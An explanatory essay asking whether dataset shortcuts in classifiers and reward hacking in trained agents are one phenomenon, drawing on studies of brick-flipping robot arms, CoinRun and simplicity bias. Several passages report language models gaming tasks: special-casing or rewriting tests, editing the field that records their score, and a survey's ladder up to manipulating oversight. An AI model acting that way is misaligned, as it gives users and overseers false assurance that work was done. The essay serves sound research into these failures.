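# Whether dataset shortcuts and exploits of a training signal are the same phenomenon

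## What is a dataset shortcut, and what is an exploit of a training signal?

Machine-learning systems sometimes earn high scores without doing what their designers wanted. A system has learned a dataset shortcut when it relies on something that happened to accompany the right answer in its training data. For example, a network that seems to recognise cows may be responding to the grass they stand on, and so fail on a cow at the beach. A system exploits its training signal when it does something that scores well but leaves the task undone. A simulated robot arm that should stack one toy brick on another may flip the brick over instead, because its programmers measured success incorrectly. Researchers often describe shortcuts and exploits in the same words, and some regard them as the same thing. Whether they are the same depends largely on how each kind of system learns.

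### Learning from labelled examples

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. The classifiers at issue here are neural networks, functions with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters, and they learn from examples that come with the right answer attached as a label. For each training example x_i the network produces a guess f(x_i; θ), where θ stands for all the parameters together. A loss function ℓ compares the guess with the label y_i and returns a number, low for a good guess and high for a bad one. Training then nudges θ, over and over, in directions that lower the average loss on the n examples:

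L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i; θ), y_i)

The formula contains the guesses and the labels. It contains nothing about how the network arrived at a guess.

The target is what the designers want the system to detect or do, in this case detect cows. A cue is any feature of the input that helps to predict the label. Horns are a cue for "cow", and so is grass if most cows in the training photographs stand in a field. The training signal is what scores the system during training, here the labels together with the loss function. The evaluator is the person, program or model that produces the training signal or judges the output. For a photo collection, the evaluators are the people who wrote the labels and the program that computes the loss.

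Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, also describe a more serious example than cows on beaches. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to tell the hospitals apart, for instance by a metal token that appeared on one hospital's scans. Because some hospitals see far more pneumonia than others, it could guess reasonably well from the hospital alone, and it had learned little about pneumonia itself.

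Nobody noticed this from the ordinary test scores because researchers usually split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other. Both parts then come from the same distribution, which makes the test an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test. A metal token that identifies the hospital in the training scans also identifies it in the test scans. An o.o.d. ("out-of-distribution") test uses data from a different distribution, such as scans from a new hospital.

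### The star-and-moon toy

Geirhos and colleagues built a very small example in which one can see everything that matters. They trained a plain network of three layers to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture the star sat in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moon in the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, it did no better than random guessing. It had learned where stars go and had not learned what they look like. (The rule it found is not even especially crude. Knowing only that a shape is at the top, or only that it is on the left, gives no help at all, so the network had to combine the two.)

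They use the toy to sort all possible decision rules into four sets, each lying inside the one before.

The widest set contains every possible rule, including rules that do not work. For example, "Answer 'star' whenever there is a white pixel" fails because moons contain white pixels too.

The next group is the training solutions, the rules that get the training pictures right. A rule that memorised each training picture would belong to this group but fail on new pictures. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting.

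The i.i.d. solutions are the training solutions that also classify new pictures from the same distribution correctly. The toy example has at least three: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller than the stars). An i.i.d. test cannot distinguish them, however many pictures it contains.

The innermost set is the intended solution, which also works on out-of-distribution tests. Pixel-counting fails when the objects' sizes are randomised, and the location rule fails when the objects are moved, but a rule based on shape works in both cases.

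A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on data like the training data but fails when an unintended cue stops accompanying the target. This definition depends on what people intended, and Geirhos and colleagues write that which solution counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder". No network could work out from the training pictures alone that it was meant to classify by shape. Under this definition, which shortcuts a network takes can also depend on its design. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so it could not have taken the location shortcut and would have learned something else from the same pictures.

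### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a system that acts) tries things out without being given the right answer, and receives a reward, a number that depends on what happens. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that learns to put away a mug. The robot gets positive rewards for bringing the mug closer to the sink and negative rewards for breaking it.

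The mathematics resembles the classifier's, with one important difference. At each time step t the agent observes the state of its surroundings, x_t, and the policy π selects an action u_t = π(x_t; θ). The surroundings change, and the agent receives a reward r(x_t, u_t). Training adjusts the parameters θ to raise the expected total:

J(θ) = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) r(x_t, u_t) ]

The factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A classifier normally learns from a fixed dataset, whereas the states in this formula result from the policy's own actions. Changing the policy therefore changes the data for the next round of training, as Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) point out in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. An agent that has stumbled on a trick that earns high reward will see many more examples of it, while a classifier has no way to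 seek out photographs with more grass in them.

Rewards also need an evaluator, which may be a person, a verifier or a reward model. A person might watch two video clips of the agent and pick the better one. A verifier is a program that checks an output and returns a reward, for example by running tests on code. Developers train a reward model on human judgements so that it can give rewards to another model.

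The reward that the evaluator computes is generally a proxy for the true reward, which would measure what the designers actually want. Sometimes designers have little choice but to use a proxy. Dharna and colleagues discuss NetHack, a dungeon game that a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that an agent with no other reward would learn nothing. Researchers therefore commonly use the game's running score, which goes up for killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters. In other tasks, nobody can write down the true reward, and Dharna and colleagues give a suitably polite tone of conversation as one example.

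### The Lego agent

The brick-flipping arm comes from Popov and colleagues at DeepMind. Their simulated arm had seven and a half seconds to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and put it on another. When they rewarded only the finished stack, the agent never learned the task, because random movements almost never stack two bricks. So they added smaller rewards for earlier steps. The agent got 0.125 for getting the fingers to the first brick, 0.25 for having the brick at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1.0 for the stack. They chose the 0.25 reward on the stated assumption that the brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it.

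Several things went wrong while they were designing these rewards. In one version the agent flipped the brick over, because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. They write little more about it. The better-known account, *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), also from DeepMind, describes a reward for the height of the red brick's bottom face when the arm is not touching it. The accounts do not match exactly, since the first places the error in a reward for grasping and the second in a reward for stacking. They agree on the essential point that the program measured the height of a part of the brick that goes up when the brick turns over.

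The height of the red brick's bottom face is a bad measure of stacking. That face is one brick's height above the table when the red brick sits on a blue brick of the same size, and about as high when the red brick is upside down on the table. A reward that depends on this height alone is therefore roughly the same in both cases, and flipping the brick is far easier than stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues note that a fuller specification would have to require that the top face be above the bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue brick. Both conditions are obvious once someone has seen the flip. The rewards did eventually work, and Popov and colleagues report policies that stacked the bricks in 95.5 percent of 1,000 random starts.

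An exploit is behaviour that the evaluator scores highly although it fails the intended task. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalises this for rewards by defining a proxy as unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. The bottom-face reward is hackable by this definition. A policy that flips the brick every time collects nearly a hundred times as much proxy reward as one that stacks the bricks once in a hundred attempts and otherwise does nothing, but it earns no true reward, while the other policy earns a little.

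### Two meanings of "reward hacking"

People usually call what the Lego agent did "reward hacking", a confusing term because they use it for two different things. The blog post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes them.

Misspecified-reward exploitation happens when training reinforces unwanted behaviour because the reward function scores it highly. The Lego flip is an example. Nobody can diagnose this kind of exploitation from the finished model alone, because it also depends on the reward that trained the model and the reward that the developers would have preferred.

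Task gaming happens when a model cheats on a task in its instructions, whatever training led it to do so. For example, a user asks for a program that passes certain tests, and the model rewrites the tests. Anyone who sees the instructions and the output can recognise task gaming without knowing how the developers trained the model.

The two often coincide. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) cites a statement by Anthropic that its model Claude Sonnet 3.7, when users gave it coding problems, sometimes wrote code that handled only the specific test cases instead of solving the general problem. Anthropic attributed this at least in part to reinforcement learning that had rewarded the same behavior during training.

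The same researchers looked for a wider link by comparing four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Gaming rates rose in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent, with much larger increases on coding tasks than on others. Faulty rewards may have taught all these models to cheat, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did not have the training runs to confirm this. They also mention the possibility that the models generalised from honest reasoning in training to more gaming afterwards.

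A misspecified reward can also produce unwanted behaviour on its own. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins at odd moments. According to Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the cause was a reward model that OpenAI had built to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins, and that further training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI writes in *Where the goblins came from* that its remedies included removing the reward that favoured goblins and filtering the training data. The models were not cheating, since a user who asked for help with a spreadsheet could still get it, along with an irrelevant mention of a goblin.

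The best evidence for task gaming without a faulty reward is an experiment by Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems with visible test cases, one of which was wrong. They added a hidden instruction to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing them, and the model did so 28 percent of the time. They then removed the instruction and trained the model on only the honest solutions. After training, the model special-cased tests on new problems of the same kind more often than it had before. They attribute this to the reasoning that came with the honest solutions, which focused on the tests. Half of the retained reasoning traces mentioned test cases, and in about a third the model stated an intention to pass them.

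A model can learn to game tests from data in which no answer games a test. The training signal does seem to have been perfect only for the final answers, since it also reinforced the reasoning that led to them. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated at high rates, cheated less after the same training, and Azarbal and colleagues say their procedure is almost certainly not why today's leading models game tests.

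Misspecified-reward exploitation and task gaming can both be exploits. The first exploits the evaluator that trained the model, while the second may exploit any test, grader or customer that evaluates the model later.

### What turns on the question

There is plenty of evidence of shortcuts, and anyone with the network and a suitable out-of-distribution test can look for one. Exploitation of a misspecified reward is harder for outsiders to establish because they need to know the reward. If shortcuts and exploits are the same phenomenon, the evidence that networks learn shortcuts is also evidence that trained models will exploit loopholes in their objectives, including in systems whose rewards outsiders never see. If the two are merely similar, a classifier's use of shortcuts to recognize cows is not evidence about whether a coding agent will tamper with its tests.

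Some writers already treat the question as settled. Rogero counts the pneumonia classifier as a case of reward hacking, arguing that reward hacking doesn't require reinforcement learning, only a measure that stands in for another. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) discusses reward models that favour an answer for its length or formatting, and treats "shortcut learning" and "goal misgeneralization" as two names for this behaviour. (Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system that received correct feedback in training competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations.) This usage is convenient, but it lets people treat evidence about one phenomenon as evidence about another before anyone has checked that it applies.

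"Same" can mean at least five things here, and a yes to one does not bring the others with it.

- Cause. The star-and-moon pictures left several rules equally good, while the Lego reward gave marks for the wrong result. These may be two forms of one mistake by the designers, or two different mistakes.
- Selection mechanism. Many solutions would have scored well, and training arrived at a particular one: location in the toy, flipping on the table. A common explanation might be simplicity bias, the tendency of neural network training to find simple functions that fit, if it applies to actions as it does to pictures.
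- Visible signature. A shortcut shows itself by a high score on an i.i.d. test and a low one on an o.o.d. test. An exploit might leave the same pattern, or it might be plain during training to anyone who watches the arm.
- Spread to new situations. The location rule gives wrong answers once the shapes move. A model that has learned to game one kind of test may do something else when it meets an unfamiliar one, such as look for a new way to cheat.
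- Cure. Pictures with stars and moons in every corner would make location useless as a cue. It is much less clear what more practice would do for the Lego agent while the program went on measuring the wrong face of the brick.

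## Why do many researchers treat them as one phenomenon?

The usual argument for treating shortcuts and exploits as one phenomenon is that training favours a high score, and the easiest way to get one is often not what the designers intended. This applies to both classifiers and policies because both are functions.

### The argument in steps

Let s(f) be the score that training gives to a function f. For a classifier, this is the negative average loss, so that higher is better, and for an agent it is the expected total reward. Let f* be the intended function and g a rival. Let c(f) measure how hard f is for a given network to learn under a given training method.

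1. Training moves the network towards functions with a high s.
2. Several functions have a high s, including both f* and g.
3. Their scores are equal or nearly equal, s(g) ≈ s(f*), so the score provides little or no pressure to move from g to f*.
4. The rival is easier to reach, c(g) < c(f*), so training tends to end at g.
5. None of this depends on what the designers intended, so g may fail at the task.

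The scores don't have to be exactly equal. Suppose that training behaved as if it maximised s(f) − λc(f), where λ sets how much difficulty matters. The rival would then win whenever

s(f*) − s(g) < λ [c(f*) − c(g)]

so a function with a slightly worse score can win if it is much easier to learn. (Ordinary training does not calculate c, and the formula is only a way of picturing the trade-off.)

For the star-and-moon pictures, f* classifies by shape and g by location. Both get every training picture right, and the network learned to use location. With the cow classifier, the scores can be nearly equal instead. If a few of the training cows stand on sand, a grass detector scores a little lower than a cow detector, but the network may still learn to detect grass.

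For the Lego agent, f* stacks the bricks and g flips one over. A reward for the height of the bottom face is about the same for both. To stack, the arm must grasp, lift, align and release a brick, so an arm moving almost at random is much more likely to knock one over. Once the agent reliably flips the brick, learning to stack would earn it almost no extra reward.

### Who makes the argument

Geirhos and colleagues list reward hacking as one form of shortcut learning, alongside failures in computer vision, language processing and automated hiring. Their example is an algorithm that paused Tetris so that it could not lose, instead of learning to play. They equate the difficulty of writing a good reward function with that of writing one free of shortcuts. They also include robots that work in simulation but fail in the real world because they have adapted to details of the simulator.

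Their boldest claim is that deep networks "always learn the easiest possible solution to a problem". They say that how easy a solution is depends on the network's architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation method. An agent that learns from rewards has a counterpart to each of these, so the account could also apply to such agents, not only to classifiers.

In her Lil'Log post *Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Lilian Weng more cautiously calls shortcut learning in classifiers "a concept closely related to reward hacking". Her example is a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow behind the wolves. She connects this with empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model with the lowest loss on the training data because nobody knows the full distribution. A model chosen this way will use any informative feature, including an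 unreliable one.

Deng and Yang (2024) quote that sentence and coin the term "Data-Induced Reward Hacking". They use it for cases where people happened to prefer longer answers, so a model trained on their preferences learns to write at length instead of writing well. The two literatures overlap most on reward models that pick up such correlations, and *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* names these correlations as a primary cause of reward hacking.

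IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* divides the cases differently. It describes experiments that Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026. The researchers used rewards to train language models in settings with planted loopholes. In one experiment, the models behaved safely or unsafely depending on the prompt's writing style, which is a cue in the ordinary sense. In another, the models could raise their score by editing the field that recorded it.

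IBM Research says these exploits reflect shortcut learning, as when a classifier learns to recognise hospitals instead of cancer. But it distinguishes them from "standard reward hacking" because they can arise even when developers specify the reward correctly. Geirhos and colleagues count reward hacking as shortcut learning, so researchers who see one phenomenon still disagree about what it includes.

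The most developed version comes from a survey by a group at Fudan University. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, propose what they call the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. What people want from an output y to a prompt x depends on a large set of features z, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. The true reward r*(x, y) is a function of all of them. The evaluator computes something much simpler:

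e(x, y) = C(z; x, y)

Here C is a compression, meaning it gives the same number to outputs that differ in z. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same reward. This restates step 3 of the argument above and explains why the scores are equal.

Wang and colleagues then name three forces. Objective compression creates outputs that score well but are bad. Optimisation amplification is the pressure of training, which pushes the policy towards those outputs because, they say, it takes less computation to get high reward that way, as in step 4. In co-adaptation, the policy and the evaluator change in response to each other and end up with the same blind spots. This didn't happen with the star-and-moon pictures, because their labels stayed fixed.

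The survey also ranks exploits on a ladder with four levels:

- Feature-level exploits inflate surface traits that go with high scores, such as length, politeness or agreement with the user.
- Representation-level exploits skip the work that should produce the answer, for instance by guessing it and making up the reasoning.
- Evaluator-level exploits play on the weaknesses of a particular judge or reward model.
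- Environment-level exploits interfere with the tests, logs or tools through which the evaluation takes place.

Wang and colleagues think that models move up this ladder as they become more capable, from what they call local shortcut learning to strategic manipulation of oversight. If they are right, a chatbot's long-windedness is an early stage of something much worse, and evidence about simple shortcuts matters a great deal. But the ladder only sorts cases by severity, which isn't evidence that a model with the mildest behavior will progress to the more severe kinds.

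The top level also fits the hypothesis poorly, because an agent that rewrites its tests has changed the evaluator rather than found two outputs that the evaluator scores alike. Even the bottom level differs from the example of grass and cows, because a language model can make its answers longer, whereas a classifier cannot add grass to the photograph.

### Shortcuts in lists of exploits

Collections of exploits have included dataset cases for years. Most entries in the best-known list, Victoria Krakovna's *Specification Gaming Examples*, involve agents or evolved creatures, such as a four-legged robot that had to carry a ball on its back but instead dropped it into a leg joint and wriggled along. The list also includes neural networks that researchers evolved to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. The two kinds came in alternating order, and the networks used the order without learning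 anything about the mushrooms. If the order alternates strictly, a network can get every answer right by giving the opposite of its previous answer.

In another such story, an image classifier reportedly inferred the labels from how long the computer took to fetch each picture from storage. This is an anecdote and deserves less weight than the mushroom example. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed the System* (2018) mentions another case from the list, a skin cancer model that judged lesions more likely to be malignant if the photograph included a ruler.

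Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". A classifier that relies on rulers fits this definition because it has a low loss, which was the literal specification. Any dataset shortcut would fit for the same reason. The list therefore shows how broadly researchers use the term, but not whether the ruler and leg-joint cases have a common cause.

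The mushroom networks are hard to classify as using either a shortcut or an exploit. The alternating order came from the way the experimenters ran the evaluation, not from the mushrooms, which makes the networks' trick look like an exploit. But the trick is also a decision rule that stops working once someone shuffles the examples, which makes it a shortcut. The storage-time story is ambiguous in the same way, since the information came from the machine and not from the pictures.

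Mixed cases also occur among agents. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes reward-trained agents that learned to run a search on maths problems because of a superficial cue in the prompt. A cue that accompanies the right choice in the training data can mislead a system trained on rewards just as it misleads a classifier. So if shortcuts and exploits do differ, the training method can't be what separates them.

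### What makes a cue easy to learn

Experiments can test step 4, that training tends to end at whatever solution is easiest to reach, but only if researchers specify beforehand which of two solutions is easier. Otherwise, "easiest" could just mean "whatever the network learned", which would make the step true by definition.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues did this in 2020 in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* by building datasets from features of known simplicity. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes as well as possible using that feature alone. In a linear feature, all positive examples lie on one side of zero and all negative ones on the other, so one piece is enough. In a "five-slab" feature, positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, so the boundary needs four pieces.

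One dataset had one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, and each of the 50 could predict the label perfectly on its own. After training, the researchers scrambled some of the features so that they no longer carried information about the label. They then measured how well the networks still separated positive from negative examples, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Scrambling the linear feature lowered the score to 0.5, while scrambling all 49 five-slab features left it at 1.0. The networks were therefore relying only on the linear feature, and the result was the same with 249 five-slab features.

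Shah and colleagues repeated this with pictures. They joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Several standard image networks learned to use only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 percent accuracy when given only the photographs.

In one experiment, a simple feature had 95 percent predictive power, while each of the complex features, with seven bands, had 100 percent. Networks trained on the complex features alone reached 100 percent accuracy on new data. Networks that also had the simple feature relied on it exclusively and reached about 95 percent. Their accuracy on the training data was higher, between 98.4 and 99.9 percent, presumably because they memorised many of the examples that the simple feature got wrong. Switching to the complex features could therefore have improved their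 training score only slightly.

A cue can also be easy for reasons other than simplicity in this sense. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They generated data with a core feature that predicted the label 90 percent of the time and a rival feature that was at most equally predictive. They then made the rival more available by scaling up its contribution to the input.

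Since the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would make some use of the rival. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured bias as a difference:

bias = reliance of the trained network − reliance of the optimal classifier

When the two features were equally predictive, networks favoured the more available one. When the rival feature was 64 times as strong as the core feature but predicted the label only 85 percent of the time, networks still relied on it more than they should have. The bias grew with network depth and was relatively small in linear models. A mathematical analysis of simplified two-layer networks gave the same contrast with linear models.

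They found the same thing in images, where the colour of a circle and the colour of a square each helped to predict the label. A standard image network was biased towards the larger shape even when that shape's colour predicted the label less accurately. This may be why networks learn to use backgrounds, since a field usually takes up more of a photograph than the cow does.

Both experiments support step 4 for classifiers, using measures of ease that the researchers fixed in advance. They also complicate it, because the number of pieces in a boundary and the strength of a signal are different properties. The argument treats them as a single quantity, c(f), for convenience, but neither experiment measures c(f).

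### What makes an exploit easy to learn

The evidence on the reward side is newer, and there is much less of it. The closest thing to a matching experiment is in *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026). They taught a very small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. They then trained it further on rewards from a faulty verifier that accepted both the right answer and one particular wrong answer for each problem.

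The verifier always accepted exactly one wrong answer per problem, so its error rate stayed the same while the experimenters varied how many problems shared that answer. The accepted wrong answers ranged from a different one for each of the 64 problems to the same one, say 97, for all of them.

They measured exploitation as the probability that a rewarded answer was wrong, averaged over the problems. This was about 0.128 before reward training. After training, it was 0.025 when each problem had its own wrong answer and 0.160 when all the problems shared one. True accuracy was 97.4 percent in the first case and 84.0 percent in the second.

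We would expect this from the unifying argument. If the verifier accepts 97 for every problem, a model can get full marks by always answering 97, and few functions are simpler than that. If the verifier instead accepts a particular wrong answer for each problem, the model must learn 64 wrong answers to get full marks that way, which is no easier than learning the right ones.

Li and colleagues attribute the result to the model using the same parameters for every problem. A change that makes 97 more likely on one problem therefore tends to make it more likely on others. Training on a problem raises the probability of 97 if the verifier accepts it and lowers the probability if the verifier rejects it. The size of the change depends on how often the model already gives that answer on that problem. To check this explanation, they gave every problem its own copy of the model, so that the problems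 shared no parameters. The number of problems with the same wrong answer then made almost no difference.

Their theoretical starting point bears on the argument as well. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the original model, π_ref. If training found the best possible balance between reward and penalty, the new probability of an answer would be

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

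where r is the reward and β sets the size of the penalty. Two answers with the same reward have the same exponential factor, so the odds between them stay what they were in the original model. Ideal training of this kind would not favour an easy exploit over a correct answer at all. It would make both more common and keep their ratio. Any preference for the easy exploit must come from the ways in which real training departs from that ideal, and sharing parameters between problems is one of them.

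The average of 0.160 is high largely because one run in ten ended at 0.56. The median run ended at 0.11, slightly below where the models began. Whether exploitation finished above or below its starting level depended on the size of the training steps. The upward trend was more consistent, appearing with three training methods at every step size where training did not break down. With the simplest method, exploitation rose from 0.051 to 1.000 as the wrong answer became universal, and true accuracy fell from 92.6 percent to zero.

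The model had only about 100,000 parameters, and the experimenters had put the wrong answers into its earlier training, so it did not have to discover them. Li and colleagues have not tested their explanation on full-sized language models. The experiment makes a shared selection mechanism more plausible, but multiplication problems are very different from a coding task in which an agent has to find its own loophole. A classifier's cues are in its training data from the beginning, whereas an agent learns from what it tries, so an exploit it never tries has no effect on training, however simple that exploit would be.

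### Is the argument too general?

One objection is that the argument covers any learning from an imperfect score. Geirhos and colleagues apply the idea to rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint, and to a student who learns a history book by rote. Krakovna and colleagues mention a student who copies homework. Weng counts the 2008 financial crisis as reward hacking by society. If the phenomenon includes all these cases, classing shortcuts and exploits as instances of it is not very informative.

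Some definitions make it easy to treat the two as one phenomenon. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* describes misspecified-reward exploitation in terms of only the model, the reward that trained it and the true reward. With a loss function in place of the training reward, this definition fits a cow classifier that relies on grass as well as it fits the Lego agent. It does not depend on why training produced this behaviour rather than another.

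The objection applies to most of the argument, since every step except step 4 is close to a truism. But step 4 makes a prediction that could have been wrong, which is that if two solutions score about equally and an experimenter makes one easier to learn, training should shift towards it. Step 4 would have had evidence against it if the networks Shah and colleagues trained had used all fifty features, or if exploitation of the faulty verifier had depended only on its error rate.

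It also has a practical consequence, which Li and colleagues tested by comparing two repairs to a verifier. Their verifier accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, plus a different wrong answer for each one. One repair removed the shared error and the other removed all the separate ones, which eliminated the same number of mistakes. True accuracy after training was 98.7 percent when the shared error was removed and 90.9 percent when the separate errors were, and the gap grew to 38 points with larger training steps. The verifier's own reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so a developer who watched only the reward would not have noticed a problem. The number of mistakes a verifier makes is therefore a poor guide to how much harm they will do, much as a cue's predictivity does not reliably show whether a network will rely on it.

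The argument explains much less about why the scores are equal. Step 3 treats all ties alike, but the location rule gave the correct label for every training picture, while flipping the brick earned a reward despite plainly failing at the task.

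## Was the feedback wrong, or were the data too narrow?

Suppose the designers could review all of a system's training and correct each score they disagreed with. They would change nothing for the star-and-moon network, because every label was right, but they would correct many of the Lego agent's scores, because the program had repeatedly given high scores to an upside-down brick.

The difference between incorrect feedback and narrow data is probably the best reason to doubt that shortcuts and exploits are one phenomenon. The feedback is incorrect if the evaluator scored some training cases differently from how the designers would have scored them, where a training case is an input together with what the system did with it. The data are too narrow if the two scores agree on every training case, but those cases leave open which of several rules the system should follow elsewhere.

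### Goal misgeneralization

An agent can also go wrong when every reward was right. This is goal misgeneralization, and the most general definition comes from Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*. (This is Rohin Shah of DeepMind, not the Shah of the simplicity experiments.)

They begin with a scoring function s(f_θ, D_train), which measures how well the function with parameters θ does on the training data. Suppose two parameter settings, θ₁ and θ₂, both score well on D_train but lead to different behaviour on the test data, D_test. Training could find either one, depending on chance, such as the random initial parameters, and on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training method to find some functions rather than others. Simplicity bias is one of these.

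So far this describes any failure to generalise, including a system that simply breaks. The word "goal" adds a condition about capability. A model is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning would make it do the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does that task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, three things hold:

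- the model is capable of the intended task;
- its behaviour is not consistent with that task;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other task.

The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything. Shah, Varma and colleagues call their account of capability provisional.

One of their examples is an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. In training, a partner bot often visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The rewards depended only on the agent's own visits, with a penalty for each wrong sphere. When the researchers substituted a bot that took the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, steering competently round obstacles while collecting penalties. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck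 near the top of the map. This was a failure of capability, but it lost less reward than following the wrong bot.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and finishes the level by touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The agent received a reward of 10 for touching the coin and no other reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

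The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the enemies.

The agent might have learned to run to the wall, or just to move right. To find out, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, so "move right" is the better description. The training method also uses a second network, called a critic, to estimate how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and having a coin in view made no discernible difference. The two networks had apparently learned different wrong goals from the same rewards.

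Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the agent earned almost as much reward when the coin was invisible. The agent seems to have touched coins mainly by accident.

This agent was never rewarded for running past a coin. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the same reward function but with the coin placed randomly in just 2 percent of levels, and those agents were much better at going for the coin.

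In another experiment, an agent earned a reward for reaching a yellow line in a maze, and was then offered a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. This is a mistake only if the designers wanted it to seek lines rather than yellow things. The training rewards were equally consistent with either goal, much as the star-and-moon pictures were consistent with sorting by either shape or location.

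### How narrow is too narrow?

The coin was in the same place in every level, but data can vary more than that and still be too narrow. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a result about this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In their running example, a mouse should look for cheese, which is usually in the top left corner of a maze. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner.

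They call a level distinguishing if a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly can fall short of the best possible return by more than some amount C. On the other levels, pursuing the proxy perfectly is also the best way to pursue the true goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

A mouse that always heads for the corner loses nothing on the ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level. On average, then, it falls short of the best policy by at most α. Real training stops at some policy that is good enough, say within ε of the best. So if

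α ≤ ε

training may stop at the mouse that ignores the cheese. After deployment this mouse can fall short by more than βC, which is a lot if most of the new levels are distinguishing and the mistakes are costly.

The theorem shows only that this can happen, because it doesn't cover which of the good-enough policies training tends to find. The same arithmetic applies to a classifier that detects grass instead of cows when a few of the training cows stand on sand.

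The amount of contrary evidence needed seems to vary a great deal. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of levels made a large difference. But in the 2020 simplicity experiments, networks kept relying on a simple feature even though it was wrong 5 percent of the time.

### Shortcuts are closer to CoinRun than to Lego

Shah, Varma and colleagues write that spurious correlations in image classification "can be viewed as goal misgeneralization". They list the skin-cancer model that responded to rulers, the X-ray classifier that recognised hospitals, and the network that told wolves from huskies by the snow. In the last case, the experimenters deliberately chose wolf photographs that all had snow in them, and the network learned to detect snow even though the labels were correct.

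These failures can also be detected in the same way as the one in CoinRun. As Langosco and colleagues point out, an agent with a misspecified reward scores highly on that reward while misbehaving, whereas an agent whose goal has misgeneralized scores poorly. The CoinRun agent earns nothing when it misses the coin, and a wolf classifier has a high loss on a husky in the snow. In both cases the original score shows the failure once someone applies it to the right examples. By contrast, the original reward would not show the Lego agent's failure even if the agent flipped bricks in a thousand new positions.

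Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier than the intended goal, either because they depend on simpler features or because they are achieved more often. In a game where only opening chests earned a reward and each chest needed a key, their agent learned to hoard keys, and kept hoarding them when there were twice as many keys as chests. Langosco and colleagues cite Geirhos and colleagues, who also explain shortcuts by the simplicity of the features they depend on.

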